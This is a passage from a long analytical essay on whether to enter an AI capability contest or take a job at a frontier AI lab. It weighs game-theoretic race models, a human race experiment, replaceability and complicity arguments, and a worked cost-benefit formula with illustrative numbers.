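About 0.063% of people die each month, so, as with the daily break-even, a month's delay has to cut cumulative hazard by 0.063 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost by waiting. At racing speed, Gan's value for a month's delay is 8.3 points, about 130 times the break-even.

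Most of that gap comes from the assumed danger. At a given speed, the value of a month is proportional to the cumulative hazard:

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Value of a month at racing speed | Compared with a month's deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3 points | 130 times |
| 25% | 1.7 points | 27 times |
| 10% | 0.63 points | 10 times |
| 5% | 0.31 points | 5 times |

The two would be equal at a chance of about 1%.

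The other important input is how much safety researchers learn in a month. Gan sets this by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This lowers the hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, or 7.3 points for each month of the pause, so the 8.3 points are close to what Gan's assumption already implies. Both probabilities come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the 40% described a system of government risk limits, not a pause. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and the value of a month would be negative.

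Someone who accepts these inputs should want a very slow race. Under the common rule, the companies stop adding delay when another month is worth 0.25 points, because they discount future profits at that monthly rate. That gain is still four times the share of people who die in a month, so a planner who cared only about the survival of people alive today, and didn't discount their future years, would delay longer.

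Rates like this apply to the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists. A rate of 8.3 points a month is about 100 points a year, fifty times the 2 points a year used earlier to test whether an entry helps alignment enough. A contest entrant should use the higher figure only if she accepts Gan's inputs and expects her method to shorten that last stretch. If her method only makes the stretch start sooner, the time lost is time for research on weaker systems, which may be less informative.

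### Whether a bigger catastrophe deters anyone

In Gan's model, danger slows companies down, though not enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not slow them at all. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. It is aligned with probability π, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. If the first to deploy takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

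- first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, let π = 80%, I = 8 and D = 100. Each player would rather go first once V is above 10, but V must be above 35 for deploying to have a positive expected value for the player who does it. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region", where both players rush to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if neither did. If D rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 10 to 260.

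A player who trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its rival's AGI has only a 75% chance of being aligned, it wants to go first once V is above 3.75. A larger D lowers that threshold further, so in this case fear of a catastrophe speeds up the race.

The cancellation depends on the model's assumption that if a player waits, its rival always deploys, just as soon and just as dangerously, so waiting prevents nothing. If there were instead a 10% chance that nobody deploys when one player waits, then with D at 1,000 that player would want to go first only when V is above 35, rather than 10. A worse catastrophe would raise that threshold further. Tan has shown that fear doesn't deter people from doing something they are certain somebody else will do anyway.

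Sharing the prize also weakens the incentive to rush. In the example with D = 100, guaranteeing the second player about 42% of the value would delay deployment until V reached 60, when deployment becomes a net gain for the two players combined. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a similar scheme to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In the earlier case of two teams with a gap of 0.3, a promise to give away half would raise the leader's safety level from 0.3 to 0.6 if the teams valued the donations as highly as their own profits, or to 0.48 if they thought the donations 40% as bad as a catastrophe. The scheme works only if companies expect the winner to keep its promise, and a winner with very powerful AI might be able to break it.

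*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for states. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. Pausing is completely safe. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C, which can be much more than 1. The table shows how large C has to be before pausing is in a state's own interest when neither state has a lead. Technological uncertainty is how much luck, rather than a lead, decides who wins.

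| Advantage of winning (1 = winner takes all) | Technological uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if C is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, so they need a way to check on each other but have no reason to cheat.

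A gap between the states makes agreement harder. Suppose one is ahead by 0.2, with the other settings as in the first row, and C is 3. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The state behind still races, because speed is its best hope of catching up. Even if the leader paused, the state behind would stop only if C were above 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues disagree with Tan mainly because they make a different assumption about pausing. In their model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore makes catastrophe less likely, and a larger C makes pausing more attractive. The choice between the models depends on how likely one side's restraint is to prevent or delay a dangerous launch.

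They also argue that governments increasingly see C as large, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how much advantage a government would give up. Two of the seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence.

### An experiment with 338 people

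All these models assume that players work out their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They paired online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

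The small payments in each round follow an earlier model, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed. The market here was worth 4 points, and choosing Safe cost 1. If one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. They got 2 each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe.

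Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the proportion of the player's own choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, to measure their willingness to take risks.

The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards. The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions, which were that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for risk would predict their choices.

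| Maximum risk of a setback | People | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Risk mattered somewhat, since people in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often than people in the other two groups. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

The rules help explain why raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. Making that one choice is worth almost the same in both groups, about 103 points on average with a 60% maximum and 99 with a 90% maximum, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe and tying. But if both players always choose Unsafe, each expects 27 points with a 60% maximum and 7 with a 90% maximum.

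The clearest pattern in the researchers' further analysis was that people tended to copy their opponents. After an opponent had chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 2.4 times as high. Some of this effect may come from differences between pairs. When the analysis gave each pair its own baseline, the effect became much smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

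The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, participants who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this result was significant only when the analysis also accounted for each person's first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without it). When a participant had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, participants who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. All the factors together explained little of the variation in people's choices.

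The experiment gives some support to imitation as an explanation, a little to fear of falling behind, and none to temperament. It can't show that competition itself makes people careless, because every participant had a rival and a prize. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models instead of people and extends it to more than two companies. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's.

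### What carries over to a contest entrant

An ARC Prize entrant is not a player in any of these models. She deploys nothing that could cause a catastrophe, and her entry doesn't add another frontier company. If she stays out, no company sees a rival slowing down, so her decision wouldn't produce even the modest benefit that Gan finds when one company holds back.

She can still affect the companies in two ways, first by changing the gaps between them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner's precautions depend on its lead. Suppose the leading company is 90 days ahead with a safety level of 0.3, and her method speeds up only the runner-up, by half an hour. The leader's safety level then falls in proportion to its lead, and the chance of catastrophe rises by about 0.007 percentage points. That is roughly 60 times the harm from losing half an hour of alignment research, if such research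 lowers the risk by 2 percentage points a year. If her method helped only the leader, the risk would fall by the same amount, and if it helped both equally, this effect would disappear.

The 0.007 is too precise to take literally, since no company can measure its lead to the nearest half hour. But it suggests that who adopts a method may matter more than how much time it saves. A cheap technique that mainly helps weaker companies catch up spreads power, as advocates of openness argue, but it may also leave the leader less time to be careful.

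The other route is publicity, since a striking score might lead companies to put more computing power into the same line of research. In Gan's main scenario, putting one more percentage point of computing power into capability research brings the finish forward by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. If a serious entry had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading all three companies to add that percentage point, it would add about five minutes to the half hour.

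That probability is a guess, because no study has measured how companies respond to a contest result. The closest evidence is that seven startups told ARC Prize in 2024 that they had changed their priorities, but they were responding to the benchmark as a whole. A public result can also save effort if a company that would have developed the same method drops its project and uses the computing power to serve its customers. An entrant who expects a large response should increase her estimate of the speed-up in proportion. If the response would add as much speed-up as her own work, she needs twice as much alignment progress to offset it.

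The experiment is closest to her own position because it put ordinary people in a race with visible scores. If people do copy a rival's risky move, she may find it harder than she expected in March to withdraw a worrying method in October, when another team has just passed her on the leaderboard. If she has already set herself a limit, telling a friend would make it easier to keep.

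## Taking a job at a company in the race, and the argument that someone else would

Several of the estimates for a contest entrant don't fit an engineer who joins OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because she works directly for a company in the race. Her employer gets her work every day for years, while a contest method has to be adopted before it reaches a frontier company. Most of her work stays secret, so it helps her employer more than its rivals, and the employer decides what to publish. She may gain some say in how the company behaves. The high pay also gives her a motive to believe the job is harmless.

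She can resign, whereas a contestant can't take back published code. But the company keeps whatever she has already built.

### What the advisers recommend

80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the answer depends on the job and the company. It recommends some jobs in alignment research, governance, company safety policy and security against model theft. People in these jobs can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders can. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and building more powerful models, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders.

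The guide also ranks capability work by how much it speeds up AI development, with training larger models at the top and building applications near the bottom. The August 2024 ranking is now dated, because companies have since made large gains by continuing to train models after their initial training.

80,000 Hours gave milder advice in 2023, when it thought that many capability jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explain that events over the following year made them more concerned. In spring 2024, for example, several senior safety staff left OpenAI, reportedly because the company had not given their team the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

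For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capability. Eleven replied, and they disagreed widely. One thought the harm of hastening AI far outweighs any benefit, except perhaps on a careful team that keeps its results private. Another wrote, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." On that view, an employee whose work stays secret does less damage than a contestant who publishes. A third thought a junior employee's new skills would probably do more good than her work did harm. Because 80,000 Hours chose people for their range of views, the replies don't show how common each view is.

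The writer Zvi Mowshowitz draws a sharper line between alignment and capability jobs. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview from early 2024, he says a job in alignment research is acceptable if the applicant has checked that the work is real and will quit if the company asks her to do something harmful. He rejects capability jobs at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, even for someone who hopes to gain experience or influence. He estimates that only hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways, and says anyone who wants to learn about AI can do so elsewhere.

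Rogero (2025), in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, tells software engineers never to join one. He extends this advice to safety jobs because he thinks most safety work inside the companies either improves their products or gives them an excuse to keep going. He also doubts that a new employee could raise the alarm about a dangerous model, because companies show their most sensitive work to senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and the evidence may not look alarming to outsiders.

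One reply to Rogero is that alignment research achieves nothing unless the companies use it, and that to use it they need people who understand it. Another is that if the companies have even a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, someone who raises it to 20.01% has done an enormous amount of good. One person could plausibly do this. If 1,000 alignment researchers together cut the risk by 2 percentage points a year, the average researcher cuts it by 0.01 points in five years. But the reply works only if research inside a company is about as useful as research outside, which Rogero disputes.

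Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent nearly seven years studying AI at a large charitable funder, decided to join Anthropic. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that his job is to help write the description of how the company's model Claude should behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He concedes that most of the danger may come from systems that ignore such a description, however well he writes it.

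Carlsmith joined Anthropic because the work suits him unusually well and because he thinks the company probably does more good than harm, for instance by publishing alignment research and evidence of danger. He thinks some people could be right to work there even if it did more harm than good. One commenter thought his post made a better case against joining than for it, and wanted him to work for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith says he may have more valuable work to do elsewhere. His reasons would also apply to another specialist with a rare skill, but they do little to justify taking a job as an engineer making models more powerful.

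### The replaceability argument

On capability jobs, 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz and Rogero mostly agree. Someone who wants one anyway often argues that refusing would change nothing:

1. If she refuses, the company will fill the post anyway.
2. Her substitute would do about as much harm as she would.
3. So she adds little harm by taking the job.

People usually go on to conclude that taking it is permissible, which needs a further argument.

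Whether the company would fill the post depends on how many people can do the work and how much the company will pay for it. Suppose that when pay rises by 1%, the number of qualified people who want such jobs rises by s%, and the number the companies want to hire falls by d%. If one more qualified person offers to work, pay falls slightly, a few others drop out, and total employment rises by

d/(s + d) of a person

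If the companies have a fixed number of posts, d is zero and she replaces someone else. If hardly anyone else can do the work, s is close to zero and the companies gain nearly a whole extra worker. With s = 1 and d = 0.5, they gain a third of a worker. Nobody seems to have measured these values for AI research, but 80,000 Hours points to high salaries and rapid hiring as signs that companies are short of talent. If she refuses, the post can also stay empty for months, or the company can be forced to offer more.

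The substitute would probably also be worse at the job. As 80,000 Hours argues, a company that offers someone a job presumably thinks she will do it better than the next person on its list, so if the work is harmful, she would probably do more harm than that person. Interviews are poor tests of performance, so the real gap between candidates is smaller than the gap in their scores. If scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance, a candidate who beats the runner-up by one standard deviation will on average be only half a standard deviation better at the work. But a few researchers achieve far more than their colleagues, and they are the hardest to replace.

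A commenter on the post by 80,000 Hours and Koehler suggested that a safety-conscious hire might do less harm than the person hired in her place, because she would cooperate with the safety team and raise concerns. This is possible, but Mowshowitz regards such reasoning as self-deception. His view is understandable, since she would spend most of her week making models more capable and could raise concerns only occasionally. If she planned to limit the harm by doing the job badly, she would probably be fired.

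### An example with numbers

Lena, a hypothetical engineer, has an offer of a three-year job improving a frontier company's models. Suppose 2,000 people directly advance the frontier, which fits Mowshowitz's range, and she is as productive as the average one. Suppose also that 1% more researchers speeds up progress by only 0.5%, because their work overlaps. Each year of her work then brings advanced AI forward by 2.2 hours, or 6.6 hours over the three years.

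If she refuses, suppose there is an 80% chance that the company fills the post, that this takes three months, and that the runner-up gets 85% as much done. On average, the company then still gets

0.80 × 33/36 × 0.85 = 62%

of the work that Lena would have done. Only the other 38%, or 2.5 hours, is extra.

That is the effect on one company. If Lena takes the job, the runner-up will look for another, perhaps at a rival. Let r be the 62%, and let q be the chance that someone who loses out to another candidate takes a similar job elsewhere in the race, where they displace someone else on the same terms. The share of Lena's work that is extra for the race as a whole is

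(1 − r)/(1 − qr)

| Chance that a displaced candidate stays in the race | Share of Lena's work that is extra | Advanced AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 2.5 hours |
| 50% | 55% | 3.6 hours |
| 100% | 100% | 6.6 hours |

If everyone displaced by Lena's hiring finds another job in the race, the race gains all of her work, even if her employer could easily have replaced her. People who say that someone else would take the job usually overlook what that person does if they don't get it.

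The middle figure is about seven times the half hour estimated for a serious contest entry. It depends heavily on how many people are advancing the frontier, and would fall to about 43 minutes if there were 10,000. One of the 80,000 Hours advisers argued that an extra researcher hardly matters, because she would add one to the roughly 6,000 authors who attended a leading AI conference in 2021. But most of those authors did not work on frontier models, so 1 in 6,000 probably understates the share of someone who does. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which could make one engineer matter less, or more if she directs many of these systems.

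If 1,000 people do alignment research full time and Lena is as good as the average one, she would have to do about five months of it to make up for 3.6 hours of lost research time. That is about one day in seven over three years, so a job that mixes the two kinds of work could do more good than harm.

If someone else would otherwise do a job, taking it does less good as well as less harm. If Lena took an alignment post and the runner-up would have done 62% as much, only 38% of her alignment work would be extra, unless the runner-up went on to do alignment research elsewhere. She needs evidence to claim that other people could replace her in the harmful part of her job but not in the useful part. This is sometimes partly true, because experienced alignment researchers are hard to find, but it may not be true of her.

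### George the chemist

The economics can't settle whether taking a job can still be wrong when a substitute would do the same harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams tested this with an invented case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist without such scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously.

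If George refuses the job, someone else will certainly take it and do more harm than he would. Utilitarians judge an act only by how much well-being results from it, so Williams thinks they must say that George should obviously take the job. He doubts that this answer is obvious, or even right. On the utilitarian view, if George refuses, he is as responsible for what his rival does as for his own actions. Williams thinks people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and that this is closely connected with integrity.

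Williams thinks integrity involves holding to the commitments a person's life is built around, such as a career, a friendship or a cause, and not only keeping a clear conscience. George is committed to opposing these weapons. A utilitarian can count that commitment as one source of happiness among many, but George would then have to abandon it whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would produce more happiness overall. A commitment he held on those terms would hardly be a commitment.

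Williams argues that a utilitarian who adds George's guilt to the sum to reach a more comfortable answer should give it little or no weight. If taking the job is best, then guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards. Williams also objects to calling George squeamish for refusing, because that treats his revulsion as an unpleasant sensation, when George regards it as a sign that the work is wrong.

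The main objection to Williams is that the people who might die from the weapons have no interest in George's integrity. If the keener chemist would cause one more expected death than George, many people would accept George's refusal. If the difference were 10,000 deaths, his refusal would be much harder to defend. So integrity can be a reason to refuse without outweighing everything else.

In Williams's case, George's colleague knows who will take the job if George refuses and how that person will behave, while an applicant to an AI company can only guess. Williams also doesn't say what the rival does if George takes the job. If the rival finds a post in another weapons laboratory, George has not held back the research.

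Williams's argument applies only to people who already have a commitment like George's. An engineer who believes that advanced AI will do great good doesn't betray any such commitment by helping to build it, so someone who thinks she is wrong has to argue that building it is dangerous.

### Whether it makes no difference

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover (1975) observes that most people don't take seriously the excuse that someone else would do it, but that anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it very hard to reject. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, Glover accepts that an act which truly changes nothing isn't wrong because of its consequences, but argues that such acts are rarer than people think.

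One mistake is to judge a person's effect by comparing it with the whole problem. Lena's 3.6 hours are a tiny part of a race that lasts for decades, but they could still affect tens of thousands of lives. If alignment research cuts the hazard by 2 percentage points a year, losing 3.6 hours of it causes about 67,000 deaths in expectation, while the earlier arrival saves about 25,000 people who would have died waiting. Both figures have to be multiplied by the chance that AI goes well.

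Another mistake is to treat an effect too small to notice as zero. In Glover's example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager notices any single theft, but they all go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, the same as if he had taken one villager's whole lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

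The principle applies when small contributions add up gradually, as they do in research. It doesn't apply to a vote for a candidate who already has a majority, because one more vote changes nothing. An engineer is in the same position as that voter if someone who would do identical work is ready to take the job and would otherwise be idle. Glover would then ask about side effects. The engineer's refusal might make it easier for a colleague to refuse, and each departure can weaken support for the project and lead to more departures.

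Some harms increase only in large steps, so most contributions change nothing and a few change a lot. Kagan (2011) examines cases in which many people together do harm although no single act seems to matter. One answer is to count the chance that an act triggers a step. Suppose a company starts a new research team only when it has found ten suitable people. One recruit in ten completes a team and so sets ten people to work, while the other nine appear to have no effect. If Lena doesn't know which recruit she would be, she has a one-in-ten chance of setting ten people to work, so her expected effect is to add one person's work.

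Derek Parfit agrees with part of the replaceability argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. You are one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and only you could save ten other people elsewhere. Parfit says you should save the ten, because the miners will live either way. If you instead credited yourself with an equal share of the rescue, 25 lives, you would stay on the platform and the ten would die.

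Parfit nevertheless denies that an act must make a difference to be wrong. He imagines 1,000 torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of 1,000 victims. Together they cause agony. Parfit argues that each torturer acts wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if no single act harms anyone. The set must be the smallest one that would have prevented the harm if everyone in it had acted differently.

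If 1,000 engineers build a dangerous system that would not exist without them as a group, each engineer's participation can be wrong under Parfit's principle, even though the company could have managed with 999. The principle has less force if the company could replace all 1,000. The harm would then happen even if all of them refused, and the group held responsible would have to include everyone willing to take their places.

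### Complicity

A person is complicit in a wrong when she knowingly helps somebody else commit it. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if the robbers could have escaped on foot, because she knew the plan and took part in it. So the argument that someone else would take the job doesn't answer the charge of complicity. 80,000 Hours notes that common sense gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if it would get done either way.

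Governments make a similar excuse when they sell weapons to a brutal regime that could buy them elsewhere. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, because the victims are no worse off than they would have been without the sale. Christensen argues that it often fails to justify the sale.

Complicity comes in degrees. An engineer who trains the next model contributes directly and shares the company's aim of making it more powerful. A security specialist who stops criminals from stealing that model knows what the company is doing, but her work makes it safer. A cook in the canteen contributes so little, and so indirectly, that few people would blame him.

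The charge also requires that the company is doing something wrong. Carlsmith does not deny this, though someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that the public would accept it, will. He believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, that Anthropic itself could help cause human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He took the job because he thinks good work inside the company can still be right, which is a reason for accepting some complicity rather than a denial of it.

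If Lena counts taking part as a cost in itself, that cost should not shrink when the list of substitutes grows longer.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

An applicant weighing her own replaceability is probably not alone. Suppose a company has 20 posts and 60 qualified candidates. If one of the top 20 refuses, the candidate ranked 21st gets in and the company barely notices. If 30 refuse for the same reason, spread evenly through the ranking, the company can still fill every post but has to go down to about the 40th candidate. If 45 refuse, at least five posts stay empty, even though each of the 45 could truthfully say that her own refusal would make almost no difference.

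If those candidates reason similarly from the same facts, their decisions will tend to match. Some philosophers therefore think each should choose as if she were choosing for all of them. Others reply that her refusal doesn't cause anyone else's, so she should count only what her refusal causes. Both sides agree that she should count the people she persuades, and a well-known researcher who explains her refusal in public may persuade several.

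The larger the group, the more carefully she has to define its policy. Glover pointed out that the question "What if everyone did it?" has this problem because any act can be described in many ways. If everyone who worries about AI refuses capability jobs, the companies lose some talented engineers. If they refuse every job, the companies also lose the alignment researchers, a risk the 2023 essay against withdrawal warned about.

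The group must also be limited to people who would respond to the same reasons. Carlsmith makes this point about companies, some of whose leaders say they will continue whatever anyone else does. Anthropic's choice to stop would be no evidence of what those leaders would choose. Likewise, an applicant who refuses a job because of the danger isn't also deciding for the enthusiast next on the list.

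People sometimes assume, without good evidence, that others will press on. In a later essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith imagines two countries, each of which believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing cuts the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is certain to rush, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival would have held back. The argument that someone else would do it therefore depends on predicting the rival correctly, and if both countries act on that prediction, they can make it come true.

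### Pay and judgment

An applicant has to answer all these questions with a large salary on offer. That may lead her into motivated reasoning, which means looking for arguments that support what she already wants to believe, and people seldom notice themselves doing it.

Suppose half the jobs Lena considers are harmful. With no money at stake, she would approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the harmful ones, so a job she approved would have an 82% chance of being good. If the salary leads her to approve 95% of the good jobs and 60% of the harmful ones, that chance falls to 61%, though she feels just as sure as before.

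The pressure continues after she joins. Several of the 80,000 Hours advisers warn that people take on their colleagues' views. Someone could plausibly join to learn, make friends there and come to think the danger is exaggerated, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. New colleagues can also be right, so a change of mind isn't proof of bias. Carlsmith won't promise to learn nothing from Anthropic's staff, but he plans to stay in touch with people who hold other views.

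Money can also make it harder to leave or to speak out. Companies usually pay partly in shares, often on terms that reward people for staying. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Carlsmith negotiated his terms in advance. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish his other views on AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A junior engineer probably couldn't get such terms, but she can read the contract before signing.

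80,000 Hours advises employees to keep savings, maintain friendships outside the company and be genuinely ready to quit. It discloses a possible conflict of interest. A co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but readers have as much reason to check its arguments as to check an employee's.

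A commenter on 80,000 Hours and Koehler's post suggested that anyone who takes a job at a frontier AI company for the good it will do should give away at least the difference between its salary and that of a lower-paid safety job elsewhere. If she still wants the job on those terms, pay probably isn't the reason. Prestige or interesting work may still attract her, and her willingness to give up the money doesn't show that the job does any good.

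According to the Pomona College notes, Glover also worried that if people accepted that a harmful act is fine whenever it makes no difference, they would use the idea to excuse many acts that do make a difference. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for replaceability from someone who stands to gain by it.

### Which objections reach a contest entrant

A contest like the ARC Prize has no fixed number of places, so an entrant can't claim that someone else would have taken hers. She can claim that another team would have found her method, but this claim is weakest for the most original methods.

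George's objection applies to her if she is committed to slowing AI down, because the organisers openly want to speed it up. The charge of complicity also applies, but more weakly. She knowingly contributes to the organisers' aim, but neither she nor they build or release frontier models. If her project mainly helps alignment, she shares less of that aim.

She also has reason to consider the other entrants who think as she does. If hundreds of teams each decide that one more entry is harmless, their combined effect could be much larger than any of them estimated. The organisers could easily ignore one worried team that asked for a way to delay publishing dangerous methods, but they would notice if several hundred did.

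Money biases her judgment less than an employee's, since the largest prizes are rare and nobody pays her to stay. Six months of work and a place on the leaderboard may bias it more than money does. She can adapt the commenter's test by asking whether she would still enter if she had to give away the prize and submit anonymously.

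## The decision worked through with numbers for three people

A would-be entrant can put these quantities into one formula. It gives V, the net value of entering, in expected lives saved:

V = q × [d × (b − r) + A − X] − W

- q is the chance that the entry yields something that others use and that wouldn't otherwise exist.
- d is the number of days by which that result brings advanced AI forward, including any response from rivals.
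- b is the number of people saved by each day gained. About 170,000 people die every day, the figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.
- r is the number of lives lost for each day gained, because alignment researchers have a day less. It equals the hazard they would have removed that day multiplied by 8.2 billion people.
- A is the number of lives saved by any alignment idea in the entry, again a cut in hazard multiplied by 8.2 billion.
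- X is the net harm from publication, meaning lives lost to misuse minus lives saved by spreading power.
- W is the number of lives she would save through the best other use of the same months.

A life here means the chance for someone alive today to live on in a world where AI went well. Strictly, she should multiply every term by the probability that AI goes well, but that factor is the same for every term, so it can't change the sign of the result. If she thinks taking part is wrong in itself, she can subtract a further amount for that.

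### Three entrants and three levels of risk

The people and inputs below are illustrations.

Nora is a competent programmer who would tune methods that everyone in the contest already knows. Ravi has a new, general learning method. Sofia does alignment research and would use an entry to test and publicise an idea, such as a way to make a game-playing agent state its goal before it acts. If her idea caught on, it would cut cumulative hazard by 0.02 percentage points, equivalent to saving 1.64 million lives.

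| | q | d | A | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1/8,000 | 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| Ravi | 1/50 | 10 days | 0 | 100,000 |
| Sofia | 1/200 | 1 day | 1.64 million | 0 |

Ravi's publication harm is equivalent to an extra 1-in-20,000 chance of a biological attack that kills 2 billion people. Multiplying q by d gives an average speed-up of 11 seconds for Nora, 7 minutes for Sofia and nearly 5 hours for Ravi. The earlier average for a serious entrant was half an hour, so Ravi's inputs are optimistic about his method.

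The lowest of the three risk rates is half the break-even, or 85,000 lives for each day gained. The middle rate is ten times the break-even, or 1.7 million. The highest comes from Gan's main scenario, in which a month's delay during the last stretch of the race cuts the hazard by a net 8.3 points. The extra month of safety learning removes about 10.8 points, and the extra month of exposure to dangerous systems adds about 2.6. The resulting rate is 22.4 million lives a day.

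For Ravi at the middle rate, before subtracting W, the formula gives

1/50 × [10 × (170,000 − 1,700,000) + 0 − 100,000] = −308,000

| Lives, before subtracting W | Half the break-even | Ten times the break-even | Gan's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day gained (b − r) | +85,000 | −1.53 million | −22.2 million |
| Nora | +11 | −190 | −2,800 |
| Ravi | +15,000 | −308,000 | −4.4 million |
| Sofia | +8,600 | +550 | −103,000 |

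These numbers are huge for a contest entry because the formula multiplies a tiny change in risk by the number of people alive. The last column also overstates the deaths, since AI has only a 25% chance of going well in Gan's scenario. Multiplying by that chance reduces Ravi's 4.4 million to 1.1 million.

The middle column may be the most useful of the three. Gan's model gives the same rate if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 10% instead of 75%, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. (Those surveys don't assume a full-speed race, so a figure for the model should probably be higher.)

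All three columns use the person-affecting view. Counting future generations would make the first column less favourable. If background hazard is 0.1 points a year, as in the earlier example, the lowest rate is almost four times the impersonal break-even, so Nora's and Ravi's entries would do harm in every column.

### Which inputs change the sign

The next table starts from the middle column and changes one input at a time. "Size only" means no realistic value of that input turns a good entry into a bad one, or the reverse.

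| Input | Nora (−190) | Ravi (−308,000) | Sofia (+550) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being used (q) | Size only | Size only | Size only |
| Days gained (d) | Size only | Size only | Sign, above 1.07 days |
| Lives lost per day gained (r) | Sign, below 170,000 | Sign, below 160,000 | Sign, above 1.81 million |
| Cut in hazard from alignment idea | Sign, above 0.019 points | Sign, above 0.19 points | Sign, below 0.019 points |
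| Net harm from publication (X) | Size only | Size only | Sign, above 110,000 lives |
| Best other use (W) | Size only | Size only | Sign, above 550 lives |

People who argue about contests spend much of their time on q, but q doesn't determine whether an entry does good or harm. If Nora is ten times as likely to matter as she thinks, her entry does ten times as much harm at the middle rate and ten times as much good at the lowest. The size of q does affect whether a good entry is a better use of her time than the alternatives.

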